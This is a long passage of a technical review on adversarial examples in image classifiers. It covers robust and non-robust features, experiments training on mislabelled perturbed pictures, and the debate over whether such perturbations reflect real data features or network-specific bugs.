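With γ = 0.8, the label for that picture is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Training on pictures labelled this way raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50 and from 78.6% to 79.8% for the larger ResNet-152. Doubling ResNet-152's ordinary training raised its accuracy only to 79.1%. When the researchers labelled the same kind of combined pictures by shape alone, the two networks scored 76.2% and 78.6%. Since only the labels differed, this is good evidence that learning from both cues helps accuracy more than learning to favour shape, although the gains are small.

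Training on both cues also reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C from 75.0 to 67.5. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, reduced it to 53.6 without any labels for shape or texture, though accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly, to 75.8%.

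## Can a classifier learn from features that no person can see?

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether classifiers learn from patterns too faint for people to see by building training sets in which most of the labels look wrong. A picture of a cat might be labelled "deer", and its only connection to deer is an adversarial perturbation so small that the picture still looks like the same cat. Networks trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance.

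### Useful and robustly useful features

The formal definitions assume two categories, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature f(x) so that its average over all images x is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. They call a feature ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over all images and their labels. If f tends to be positive for images labelled +1 and negative for images labelled −1, most of the products are positive and so is the average. If f is unrelated to the label, the average is zero.

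A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation allowed:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

The minimum is over a set Δ of allowed perturbations δ, such as all changes below a certain total size. For each image, an adversary picks the change that most reduces f's agreement with the label. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive average in the first formula and a negative one in the second, so small changes can reverse its correlation with the label.

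Human perception enters both definitions only through the choice of Δ. If Δ contains only changes that nobody can detect, people cannot be relying on a feature that such a change reverses.

Ordinary training takes no account of the difference. In the simplest version, the loss is the negative of the average of y times the classifier's score:

loss = −E[y · (b + Σ_f w_f · f(x))] = −b · E[y] − Σ_f w_f · E[y · f(x)]

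Each feature affects the loss only through its usefulness, E[y · f(x)]. Two equally useful features lower the loss by the same amount, even if a tiny perturbation would reverse one of them. Practical loss functions are more complicated, but they are also computed from unperturbed pictures. Adversarial training averages the loss under the worst perturbation of each picture, so relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss.

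### Ten thousand weak pixels

A feature can be both very useful and very fragile if it pools many weak signals. This example uses a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let each picture have 10,000 pixels. Every pixel has an average value of 0.05y and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is nearly useless because its sign matches the label only 52% of the time. The sum of all the pixels averages 500y, with a standard deviation of only √10,000 = 100. The averages for cats and dogs are therefore five standard deviations either side of zero, and the sign of the sum is wrong about once in 3.5 million pictures.

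Shifting every pixel by 0.1 against the label lowers the average pixel of a cat picture from 0.05 to −0.05 and the sum from 500 to −500, so the classifier is almost always wrong. Yet each shift is only a tenth of the pixel's ordinary variation. Random shifts of the same size would have very little effect. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.1, the sum would typically change by about 10 instead of 1,000.

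Suppose the picture also has a visible outline, which counts as +1 if it looks like a cat's and −1 if it looks like a dog's. The outline matches the label in 95% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a shift of 0.1 reduces this only to 0.80. The sum of the pixels, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, has a usefulness of 0.98, but the perturbation changes this to −0.98. Ordinary training therefore gives more weight to the pixels, while adversarial training gives more weight to the outline.

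Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier in this model can do very well on both ordinary and perturbed pictures. If the outline is 95% reliable, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary pictures can be at most 19% accurate on perturbed ones. A classifier that uses only the outline is 95% accurate on both.

Real pixels are not independent, and the trade-off depends on assuming that the outline is sometimes wrong. But there is some sign of the same behaviour in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation.

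### A training set with the non-robust features filtered out

Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as filters. They made a "robust" version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which should make it rely on robust features.
2. For each training picture x, they recorded g(x), the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. These are the features that the last layer weighs.
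3. They took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps, to bring its numbers as close as possible to g(x).
4. They gave the adjusted picture the label of x.

The filtering works because the researchers picked the random starting picture without regard to the label of x, so whatever is left of that picture gives no information about the label on average. This assumes that adjusting the features the robust network uses leaves other features unchanged, which is hard to check directly.

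As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. They then trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way. The table gives percentage accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test pictures, with and without adversarial perturbations. A perturbation's size is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.

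| Training | No perturbation | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Control set, ordinary training | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training produced a moderately robust classifier on the robust set and a completely fragile one on the other, so robustness depends on the training pictures as well as the training procedure. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the moderately robust classifier's accuracy by no more than two points. Networks of a different design gave the same results, so the pictures probably do not merely encode the original network's weights. The classifier trained on the robust set is still less robust than the network used to make the set, as the second and third rows show.

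The control result is more surprising, because the control pictures tend to look like the random starting picture, not the picture that supplied the label, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of normal test pictures correctly. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) interprets this to mean that a classifier may need no information that people would find meaningful. That goes a little far for this set, because step 3 doesn't limit how much the pixels change, so some visible trace of the picture that supplied the label may be present.

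### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Two further sets have such a cap. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50, chose a target category t for each training picture x, and searched for the nearby picture that the network would most confidently place in that category:

x_adv = the picture x′ with the lowest loss L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The cap ε on the size of the perturbation was 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The researchers then labelled each perturbed picture x_adv with its target category t, regardless of what it showed. In one set, they chose t at random for every picture. In the other, t was always the category after the correct one in the list, so all cats were labelled "deer" and all deer "dog". They trained a network from scratch on one of these sets. It received no unperturbed pictures until the test, which used only unperturbed pictures with their correct labels.

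They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine kinds of animal, but they used a cap of 3 because its pictures are larger.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The CIFAR-10 figures are clearer evidence than those in the second column, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that make up Restricted ImageNet are dog breeds. Unless the researchers balanced the test set, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. The relabelled training sets did not bias a network towards that answer, but its score would still depend heavily on how well it recognised dogs.

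The second network did much better than guessing on new photographs, so some of what the perturbations contain must also distinguish the categories in normal photographs. Adversarial examples therefore cannot be explained entirely by accidental patterns in the first network's training pictures. If perturbations towards "deer" contained only a pattern that happened to go with "deer" in those pictures and had no connection with deer elsewhere, a second network would learn that pattern and fail on new photographs. The networks did about as well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where they scored 55% with random labels and 44% with fixed ones.

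Engstrom and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example exploits useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular network.

### Why fixed labels are the harder test

With random labels, cats are spread evenly over all ten categories, so a picture's visible content barely helps predict its label, and the network has little to learn from except the perturbations. With fixed labels, every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat. A network could fit the whole training set by learning to label cats "deer", but it would then get every normal test picture wrong. A score of 43.7% means that the network often relied on the perturbations, even though the pictures' visible content also predicted its training labels.

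Random labels also leave a loophole, because a perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly towards the assigned label. In the example with cats, dogs and 10,000 pixels, suppose the program shifts the outline and every pixel by 0.1 towards the assigned label. The table shows the average product of the assigned label and each quantity.

| | Original labels, no perturbation | Random labels | Swapped labels |
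|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Sum of the pixels | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

Under random labels, the shift raises the outline's correlation with the label from zero to 0.10. This correlation is weak but in the right direction, so a network could learn something true about outlines from it. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from visible features. Under swapped labels, the outline's correlation is in the wrong direction, so learning from it can only lower the score on normal pictures, while the sum of the pixels still correlates in the right direction. Engstrom and colleagues say that the possible contribution of visible features under random labels was one of their main reasons for making the fixed set.

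In a further test of how the two kinds of cue competed, Ilyas and colleagues counted how often the network trained on the fixed set followed the shifted rule on normal pictures, calling a cat "deer", for example. It followed the rule for 16.2% of the pictures and was right for 43.7%. They then remade the fixed set with perturbations computed for an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features. A new network trained on this set followed the shifted rule for 65.5% of the pictures and was right for only 5.8%. Evidently the visible cue was easy to learn, and the first network had relied on it less because the perturbations gave it another cue. A network trained on random labels with the robust network's perturbations was right for 25.2% of the pictures, which is better than guessing and fits the idea that the perturbations carry some visible information.

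The fixed set also makes up for a gap in the definitions. Suppose a robust, useful feature, such as the outline, is added to a useless one that is easy to shift. The sum is useful because of the first and non-robust because of the second, so it meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature even though it contains no invisible information about the category. If real networks relied on such sums, perturbing a picture would change only the useless part, the outline would stay paired with the wrong label, and training on the fixed set would fail.

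*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a variation in which the researchers removed all the cat pictures from a training set of this kind. The network still recognised normal cats, although it had learned about them only from perturbations added to other pictures. It failed on frogs, because the removed cat pictures were the ones labelled "frog". It tended to call frogs trucks, the label on the perturbed frog pictures. So the network had also learned from the visible content, and apparently used it when it had no perturbations from which to learn the "frog" label.

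### What a perturbation contains

It is still puzzling that a faint pattern computed for one picture should carry information about a whole category. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, work this out for a network with a single hidden layer and two categories. They assume that the training pictures, treated as lists of numbers, are almost unrelated to one another. The perturbation towards a target label t then has the form

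δ = ε · t · S / ‖S‖, where S = Σ_k λ_k · y_k · x_k

x_k and y_k are the training pictures and their labels, and the λ_k are positive weights. The sum S adds all the cat pictures and subtracts all the dog pictures. The perturbation is a faint superimposed average of the entire training set, though it may look like noise.

The decision rule of a network trained on the relabelled pictures then has two parts, one from the pictures and one from the perturbations. If the labels are random, the contributions of the pictures largely cancel out, while those of the perturbations all point the same way. For a test picture with a little in common with each of the N training pictures, the first part shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the second only in proportion to 1/√N, so with enough training pictures the perturbations determine the network's answer. The theory also covers perturbations added to random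 noise and perturbations of only a few pixels.

Their second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the assumption about the pictures but requires a very wide network, whose weights hardly change during training. It also cites higher accuracies for networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples: 92% on MNIST, 54% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 77% on CIFAR-10. The proofs make the effect much less mysterious, though they cover networks far shallower than those like ResNet-50.

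### Why perturbations transfer between networks

A perturbation computed for one network often fools others, even if they have a different design and learned from different pictures. We would expect this in the example with 10,000 pixels, because any classifier that has seen enough cats and dogs will give most of the pixels a positive weight. The same shift of 0.1 therefore fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues give the same explanation for real networks, which they think learn similar non-robust features from similar photographs.

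To test this, they trained networks of five designs on the fixed-label set made with ResNet-50. A design that does well on this task can evidently learn the features in ResNet-50's perturbations, so normally trained networks of the same design should be easier to fool with adversarial examples computed for ResNet-50. The results matched this prediction. Engstrom and colleagues add that when another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, deliberately built perturbations that did not transfer, new networks could not learn to classify from them.

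Five designs is a small sample, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 might raise both measurements. But resemblance alone would not explain why networks trained on these perturbations can classify normal photographs.

### Two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which they can calculate exactly where the fragility comes from. There are two equally common categories, and the data for each form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. The clouds are centred on μ and −μ and have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, this amounts to giving direction i the weight

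w_i = μ_i / σ_i²

where σ_i² is the variance in that direction. A direction with very little spread gets a large weight even if the centres are close together.

Suppose a classifier scores each image with a weighted sum of its positions along two directions. In the broad direction, the two categories are centred at ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the weight is 1. In the narrow direction, they are centred at ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the weight is 40. The score for the positive category averages 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. A shift of 0.2 against the label in the narrow direction lowers that average by 8, to −3, and accuracy falls to 9%. The same shift in the broad direction lowers the average by only 0.2.

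The classifier in effect measures distances relative to the spread of the data, while the adversary's cap treats a change of 0.2 as equally small in every direction. The first theorem expresses the damage from this mismatch. If the adversary pays a penalty of strength C for larger perturbations, the classifier's loss rises by

Σ_i (1 + 1/(C · σ_i² − 1))² − d

where d is the number of directions. For a given total variance, the rise is smallest if the variance is the same in every direction. With two directions and C = 4, for instance, it is 1.56 for variances of 1 and 1, but 3.44 for variances of 1.5 and 0.5.

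According to the second theorem, adversarial training finds the same centres but replaces each variance with a larger number:

s_i = σ_i²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ_i²/λ + σ_i⁴/4)

The term 1/λ increases with the size of the perturbations allowed. If 1/λ is 0.1 in the example above, the variance in the broad direction rises from 1 to 1.19, and the variance in the narrow direction rises almost fiftyfold, from 0.0025 to 0.117. The weights change from 1 and 40 to 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy on unperturbed data drops to 86%, but it is still 82% after the shift of 0.2 in the narrow direction.

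An adversary would follow the direction in which the score changes fastest. The third theorem shows that adversarial training can bring this direction closer to the line joining the two centres. In the example, the angle between the direction and the line shrinks from 83 to 40 degrees, so a perturbation computed for the robust classifier looks more like a real change from one category to the other.

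A more robust classifier is less accurate in this example, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, but this is not always true. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an arrangement of data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds an accurate but fragile one.

### Accuracy gained and lost in medical images

CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet are collections of everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images from the MedMNIST collection, including tissue samples, chest X-rays and ultrasound. They reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels and limited the perturbation to 4 of 255 brightness steps for each pixel value.

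Networks trained only on the mislabelled images scored well above chance on all five sets. On PathMNIST (tissue samples), they reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), they reached 81.62%, compared with 50%. These figures average the accuracy over the categories, so that common ones do not dominate. Because Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, here too an unknown part of the scores may come from features that a doctor could see.

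They also compared ordinary networks, which can use every feature, with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds of network on normal images and on images with artificial defects such as blur, noise and heavy compression.

| | Normal images, ordinary training | Normal images, adversarial training | Corrupted images, ordinary training | Corrupted images, adversarial training |
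|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered scores on normal images by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets. On corrupted images, it raised scores for every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST, often by a lot. Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are worth using only if new images will resemble the training images.

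The gain in accuracy on normal images is more convincing than the explanation for the loss on corrupted ones. Adversarial training constantly exposes a network to altered images, which may help it handle noise and blur regardless of which features it uses. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training the ordinary networks on corrupted images might narrow the gap. They also note that real differences between hospitals could have different effects from artificial defects, and that they tested only one convolutional design.

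Non-robust features may also cause errors on normal pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained, or robust, one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Only the ordinary network classified 10.00% of the pictures correctly, and only the robust network classified another 4.28% correctly. Zhang and colleagues believe that fine patterns caused the ordinary network's errors on the second group. When they filtered out the high frequencies, it classified 31.8% of that group correctly.

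That recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had selected pictures that the ordinary network got wrong, so its accuracy started at zero and any alteration could only raise it. Two networks trained separately will also disagree about some pictures by chance. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the group, but about as many others took their place, as one would expect if many of them were borderline cases. The misleading patterns also seem to depend on the picture they occur in. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified picture into a correctly classified one, the altered picture received the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases.

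## Are the invisible features in the data or in the network?

If a faint perturbation makes a network call a cat "deer", the network may have a flaw of its own, such as an accidental rule about pixels, or it may have learned a real pattern in photographs of deer, which the perturbation imitates. Engstrom and colleagues describe these as two possible worlds, with adversarial examples coming from bugs in the first and from features in the second.

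If an invisible feature is in the data, independently trained networks can learn it too, so changing it should fool them as well. The feature should also help a new network classify new photographs. Neither should be true of a flaw in one network. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that programs written separately, even in haste, would be unlikely to share the same bug, yet adversarial examples often fool several networks in the same way. But networks are less independent than that, since researchers train them by much the same procedure on similar pictures, so they might share a flaw that has nothing to do with photographs. Classifying new photographs is therefore the better test, and the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbed, mislabelled pictures succeeded at it.

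In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on their paper, with replies from the same research group. Several commenters had run new experiments.

### Perturbations that a new network cannot learn from

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to build perturbations that exploit only the flaws of one network. The usual search follows the slope of the loss, which may point partly towards real properties of the target category. A search that turns a dog into "airplane", for instance, may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and searched for a perturbed picture x′ that minimises

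L(f, x′, t) + average_i L(f_i, x′, y)

Here f is the attacked network, t the target category, f_i the ten other networks and y the correct label. The first term is low if the attacked network gives the wrong answer, and the second is low if the others still give the right one.

The table compares these perturbations with ordinary ones. The first two columns of numbers show the share of perturbed pictures that the attacked network and a newly trained one put in the target category. For the last two columns, Nakkiran trained a network on a fixed-label set, in which every cat is labeled "deer", and tested it on normal pictures.

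| Perturbation | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | Correct on normal pictures | Follows the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cap on each pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same cap | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, cap on total size | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same cap | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the network they were made to attack but almost never fool a new one. A network trained on the perturbed images learns to call anything that looks like a cat a "deer", so it does worse than guessing on normal pictures.

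This result is slightly ambiguous because the second term of the search also rewards anything that raises the ten networks' confidence in the correct category. The perturbation might strengthen the cat features of a cat labelled "deer", which would itself teach the new network the wrong rule. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a version of the experiment with random labels, which avoid this problem. The new network scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations, so Nakkiran's perturbations contain almost nothing that helps with new photographs.

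Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Every picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A classifier that used average brightness would withstand a shift of 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures was still robust after one pass through the data. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, a shift of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, it had to learn small exceptions throughout the space of pictures, and these left a wrong answer close to almost every picture.

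Engstrom and colleagues accept both results but maintain that repairing bugs will not get rid of adversarial examples, because some come from useful features. They add that the black and white squares cause no trouble without wrong labels or overfitting, so the data matter there too. Their argument that a network trained on the fixed-label set learns more from the perturbations than from the visible content is weaker. That was true in their own experiment, but the opposite happened in Nakkiran's first row, where the network scored 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the true ones. Which cue the network learns more from evidently depends on the kind of perturbation, although 23.7% is still far above the 2.5% that a network scores when the perturbations contain nothing useful.

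### Faint traces of visible features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network trained with random labels could learn from slight shifts in visible features. Goh used a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. For at least 80% of the test pictures, no perturbation of size 0.25 or less changes this classifier's answer. The classifier gives each picture ten category scores. Each score is a weighted sum of pixels, so Goh could calculate exactly how far a perturbation can move it. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the perturbed, mislabelled pictures, using only these ten scores for each picture.

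Goh's linear classifier, which used only robust features, scored 23.5% on normal pictures after training with random labels and 6.81% after training with fixed ones. Robust features therefore explain part of the success with random labels. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the score for Restricted ImageNet. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 63.3%, so the robust share may be larger than Goh's comparison implies. It could also be smaller, because guessing would give 10% and Goh's features only had to withstand perturbations half as large as those in the training pictures. Goh calls the figure a weak lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can.

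The 6.81% accuracy is below chance, as expected if visible features point to the wrong label in the fixed set. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the full network's 44% accuracy on that set, and Engstrom and colleagues agree.

A second comment, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looks for such features in linear classifiers, where a simple formula applies:

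robust usefulness = usefulness − ε/σ

ε is the size of the perturbation and σ is the standard deviation of the pictures along the feature's direction. If a feature has a usefulness of 0.4 and the pictures vary along it by 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.25 lowers its usefulness to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Goh applied this to the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10, after splitting the pictures into uncorrelated directions of variation. Directions of fine detail were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single direction was both useful and fragile. But the sum of many fragile directions, each of little use alone, was both. A useful non-robust feature in real photographs may therefore resemble the 10,000 weak pixels in the earlier example, with no one place in the picture where it could be pointed out.

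The previous section's objection about sums of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one also comes from Goh's comment. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definitions allow such sums.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

A network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures have not been perturbed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test pictures. Wallace then had it label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18, trained only on these pictures with the first network's wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the test pictures.

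In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace regards these results as distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The errors pass on what the first network learned, and on this view learning from adversarial examples is a special case of distillation.

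Engstrom and colleagues reply that distillation of this kind supports their thesis. A half-trained network may have learned that frogs often appear on green backgrounds and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such errors learns the same association, which helps it classify new photographs because frogs do often appear on green backgrounds. If the first network had learned only accidental patterns, the new network would not have learned anything that works on new photographs. They also point out that the labels on Nakkiran's perturbed pictures match the attacked network's answers, as Wallace's do, yet new networks learn nothing useful from them, so agreement with a trained network is not enough to teach a new one.

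The reply is convincing about what the new network learns, but Wallace's results still matter for the interpretation. A green background is visible, so success after training on wrong labels does not by itself prove that invisible features exist. Ilyas and colleagues chose their labels by a random draw or a fixed rule, not from a network's predictions for each picture as Wallace did. What the first network had learned could therefore reach the new one only through the perturbations.

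Wallace's smallest example shows that a network can also pass on a boundary that reflects no real pattern. Wallace assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a small network to fit them all, and then trained a second network only on adversarial examples for the first. The second network gave 23 of the original points their original labels, where guessing would give 16. Since there was no real pattern to learn, it had partly copied the first network's arbitrary boundary. New points in this example would have no correct labels. The test on new photographs matters because they do have correct labels, and an arbitrary boundary would not help a network recognise a new photograph of a deer.

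### How many adversarial examples are bugs?

Once both kinds of perturbation exist, the question becomes how often an ordinary attack uses each. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measures this with four extra networks that have the same design and training as the attacked one but different random starting weights. The researchers average the four networks' output probabilities, p, and compute

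score = JS(p(x), p(x′)) / (average JS between normal pictures of the two categories)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the score is near 1, the other networks' probabilities differ as much between the original picture x and the perturbed picture x′ as between a real cat and a real deer. If it is near 0, the perturbation has hardly affected the other networks, and the researchers call that perturbation an adversarial bug.

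For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the answer depended on the size of the perturbation. Among successful attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1 of 255 brightness steps, 64.3% scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. For an adversarially trained network, it was 36.6% at 8 steps and 3.5% at 32. So larger perturbations mostly change something the networks have in common.

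A low score does not prove that a perturbation is a bug. The perturbation might change a shared feature just enough to alter the attacked network's classification but not the others'. The smallest perturbations succeeded on only about a third of the pictures, probably those already close to the boundary between categories. A high score does not rule out a bug either, since four networks of the same design may share a flaw. The researchers expect a continuous range between the two kinds of perturbation.

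Two further experiments suggest that the distinction is still real. The researchers first applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to the perturbed pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, but those built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and mostly went back to the correct one. The researchers then trained a network by sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the weights shift slightly. This seemed to remove many of the bugs without making the shared features less fragile. The share of low-scoring attacks at 1 step fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average perturbation needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

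### Do the features survive other kinds of training?

All these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn in other ways. They tested three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion training, which removes added noise.

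The researchers made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' filtering method. They trained a network on each version with each of four training methods, including ordinary training with labels, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features. Relative usefulness is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy from the same procedure with the original pictures. The lowest value across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust version scored 0.645 with labels but 0.141 with diffusion training and 0.074 with contrastive learning.

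These results do not refute the claim that non-robust features predict the category, which is all Ilyas and colleagues mean by "useful". A network that learns without labels from a picture of a cat with a faint deer pattern will mostly learn about the cat, which is of little help if the picture is then labeled "deer". Noise and heavy alterations during training may also obscure faint patterns.

A reverse experiment is harder to explain this way. Starting from random noise, Li and colleagues made non-robust sets from networks that had learned without labels. Contrastive learning on the set made from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy. Training with labels on the same set gave only 18.7%, although such training usually picks up faint patterns easily. Different training methods therefore seem to rely on partly different non-robust features.

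Transfer also depends on the training method. Perturbations passed easily between three designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Some of this depends on how the perturbations were computed. Those computed with the full contrastive loss lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simplified version, which pushes a picture's features away from their original values, lowered it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly left accuracy at 0.8%.

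Li and colleagues also doubt that the robust version of CIFAR-10 makes networks robust. They used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than Ilyas and colleagues used. At a perturbation size of 0.5, a network trained with labels on the robust version kept 18.9% accuracy, slightly below the original study's 21.9%. Accuracy fell to 12.4% when each pixel value could change by 4 steps, but a drop was to be expected because such a perturbation can reach a total size of 0.87. With contrastive learning on another robust version, accuracy under attack was 0.2%, but training with labels on that version also gave only 3.5%.

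However, training on a robust set protects a network far less than adversarial training does. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that when an attack can change each pixel value by 8 steps, accuracy is 2.0% for a network trained on a robust set and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Li and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that data are not the only source of vulnerability. The later paper offers another explanation. Most successful attacks on the network trained on the robust set changed features that it shared with similar networks, so non-robust features had come back even though the filter should have removed them. The researchers suggest that robust features are built from many non-robust ones, which a new network can learn separately.

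### Invisible parts of visible patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) provides evidence for that idea. A non-robust feature might respond to a regularity in the photographs that is unrelated to what people see in them. Or it might respond to a small part of a visible pattern, such as a patch of a dog's nose, which means little by itself but always appears with the dog. Springer and colleagues describe this second kind of feature as entangled with the robust feature.

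To find out whether networks learn entangled features, researchers trained a ResNet-50 on perturbed, mislabelled pictures so that it would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested it on pictures filtered through an adversarially trained network so that only robust features should predict the category. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the ResNet-50 would score at chance.

After training with random labels on CIFAR-10, the network scored 21% to 23% on these pictures, where chance is 10%. Leakage of robust features could explain that, so the researchers repeated the test with fixed wrong labels. It then scored 11% to 14%, depending on how robust the filtering network was. A smaller network scored 22% to 24% on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, where chance is about 11%.

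The margin on CIFAR-10 is small, but misleading visible features were pulling the score down, so the margin probably understates the effect. The ImageNet result is stronger. The filter may not work as intended, since adjusting a picture's robust features may also change some non-robust ones. But if a program cannot add a dog to a picture without also adding the faint patterns that go with dogs, the two kinds of feature are in a sense entangled.

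Springer and colleagues also found that robustness affects how widely networks share their features. An ordinary network recognised 58.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures filtered through another ordinary network, but 79.9% of those filtered through a slightly robust one. Attacks computed for a slightly robust network were also much better at making other networks give a chosen wrong answer. Very fragile features seem to vary more from one network to another than slightly sturdier ones do, so the features that transfer best may lie between the plainly visible and the most fragile.

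### Three features in two dimensions

Other researchers look for the cause of the fragility in how a network stores its features. Each layer represents a picture by a fixed number of values, called dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which they call superposition.

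Take a layer with two dimensions and three features: stripes, wheels and feathers. Their directions can spread out evenly, 120 degrees apart:

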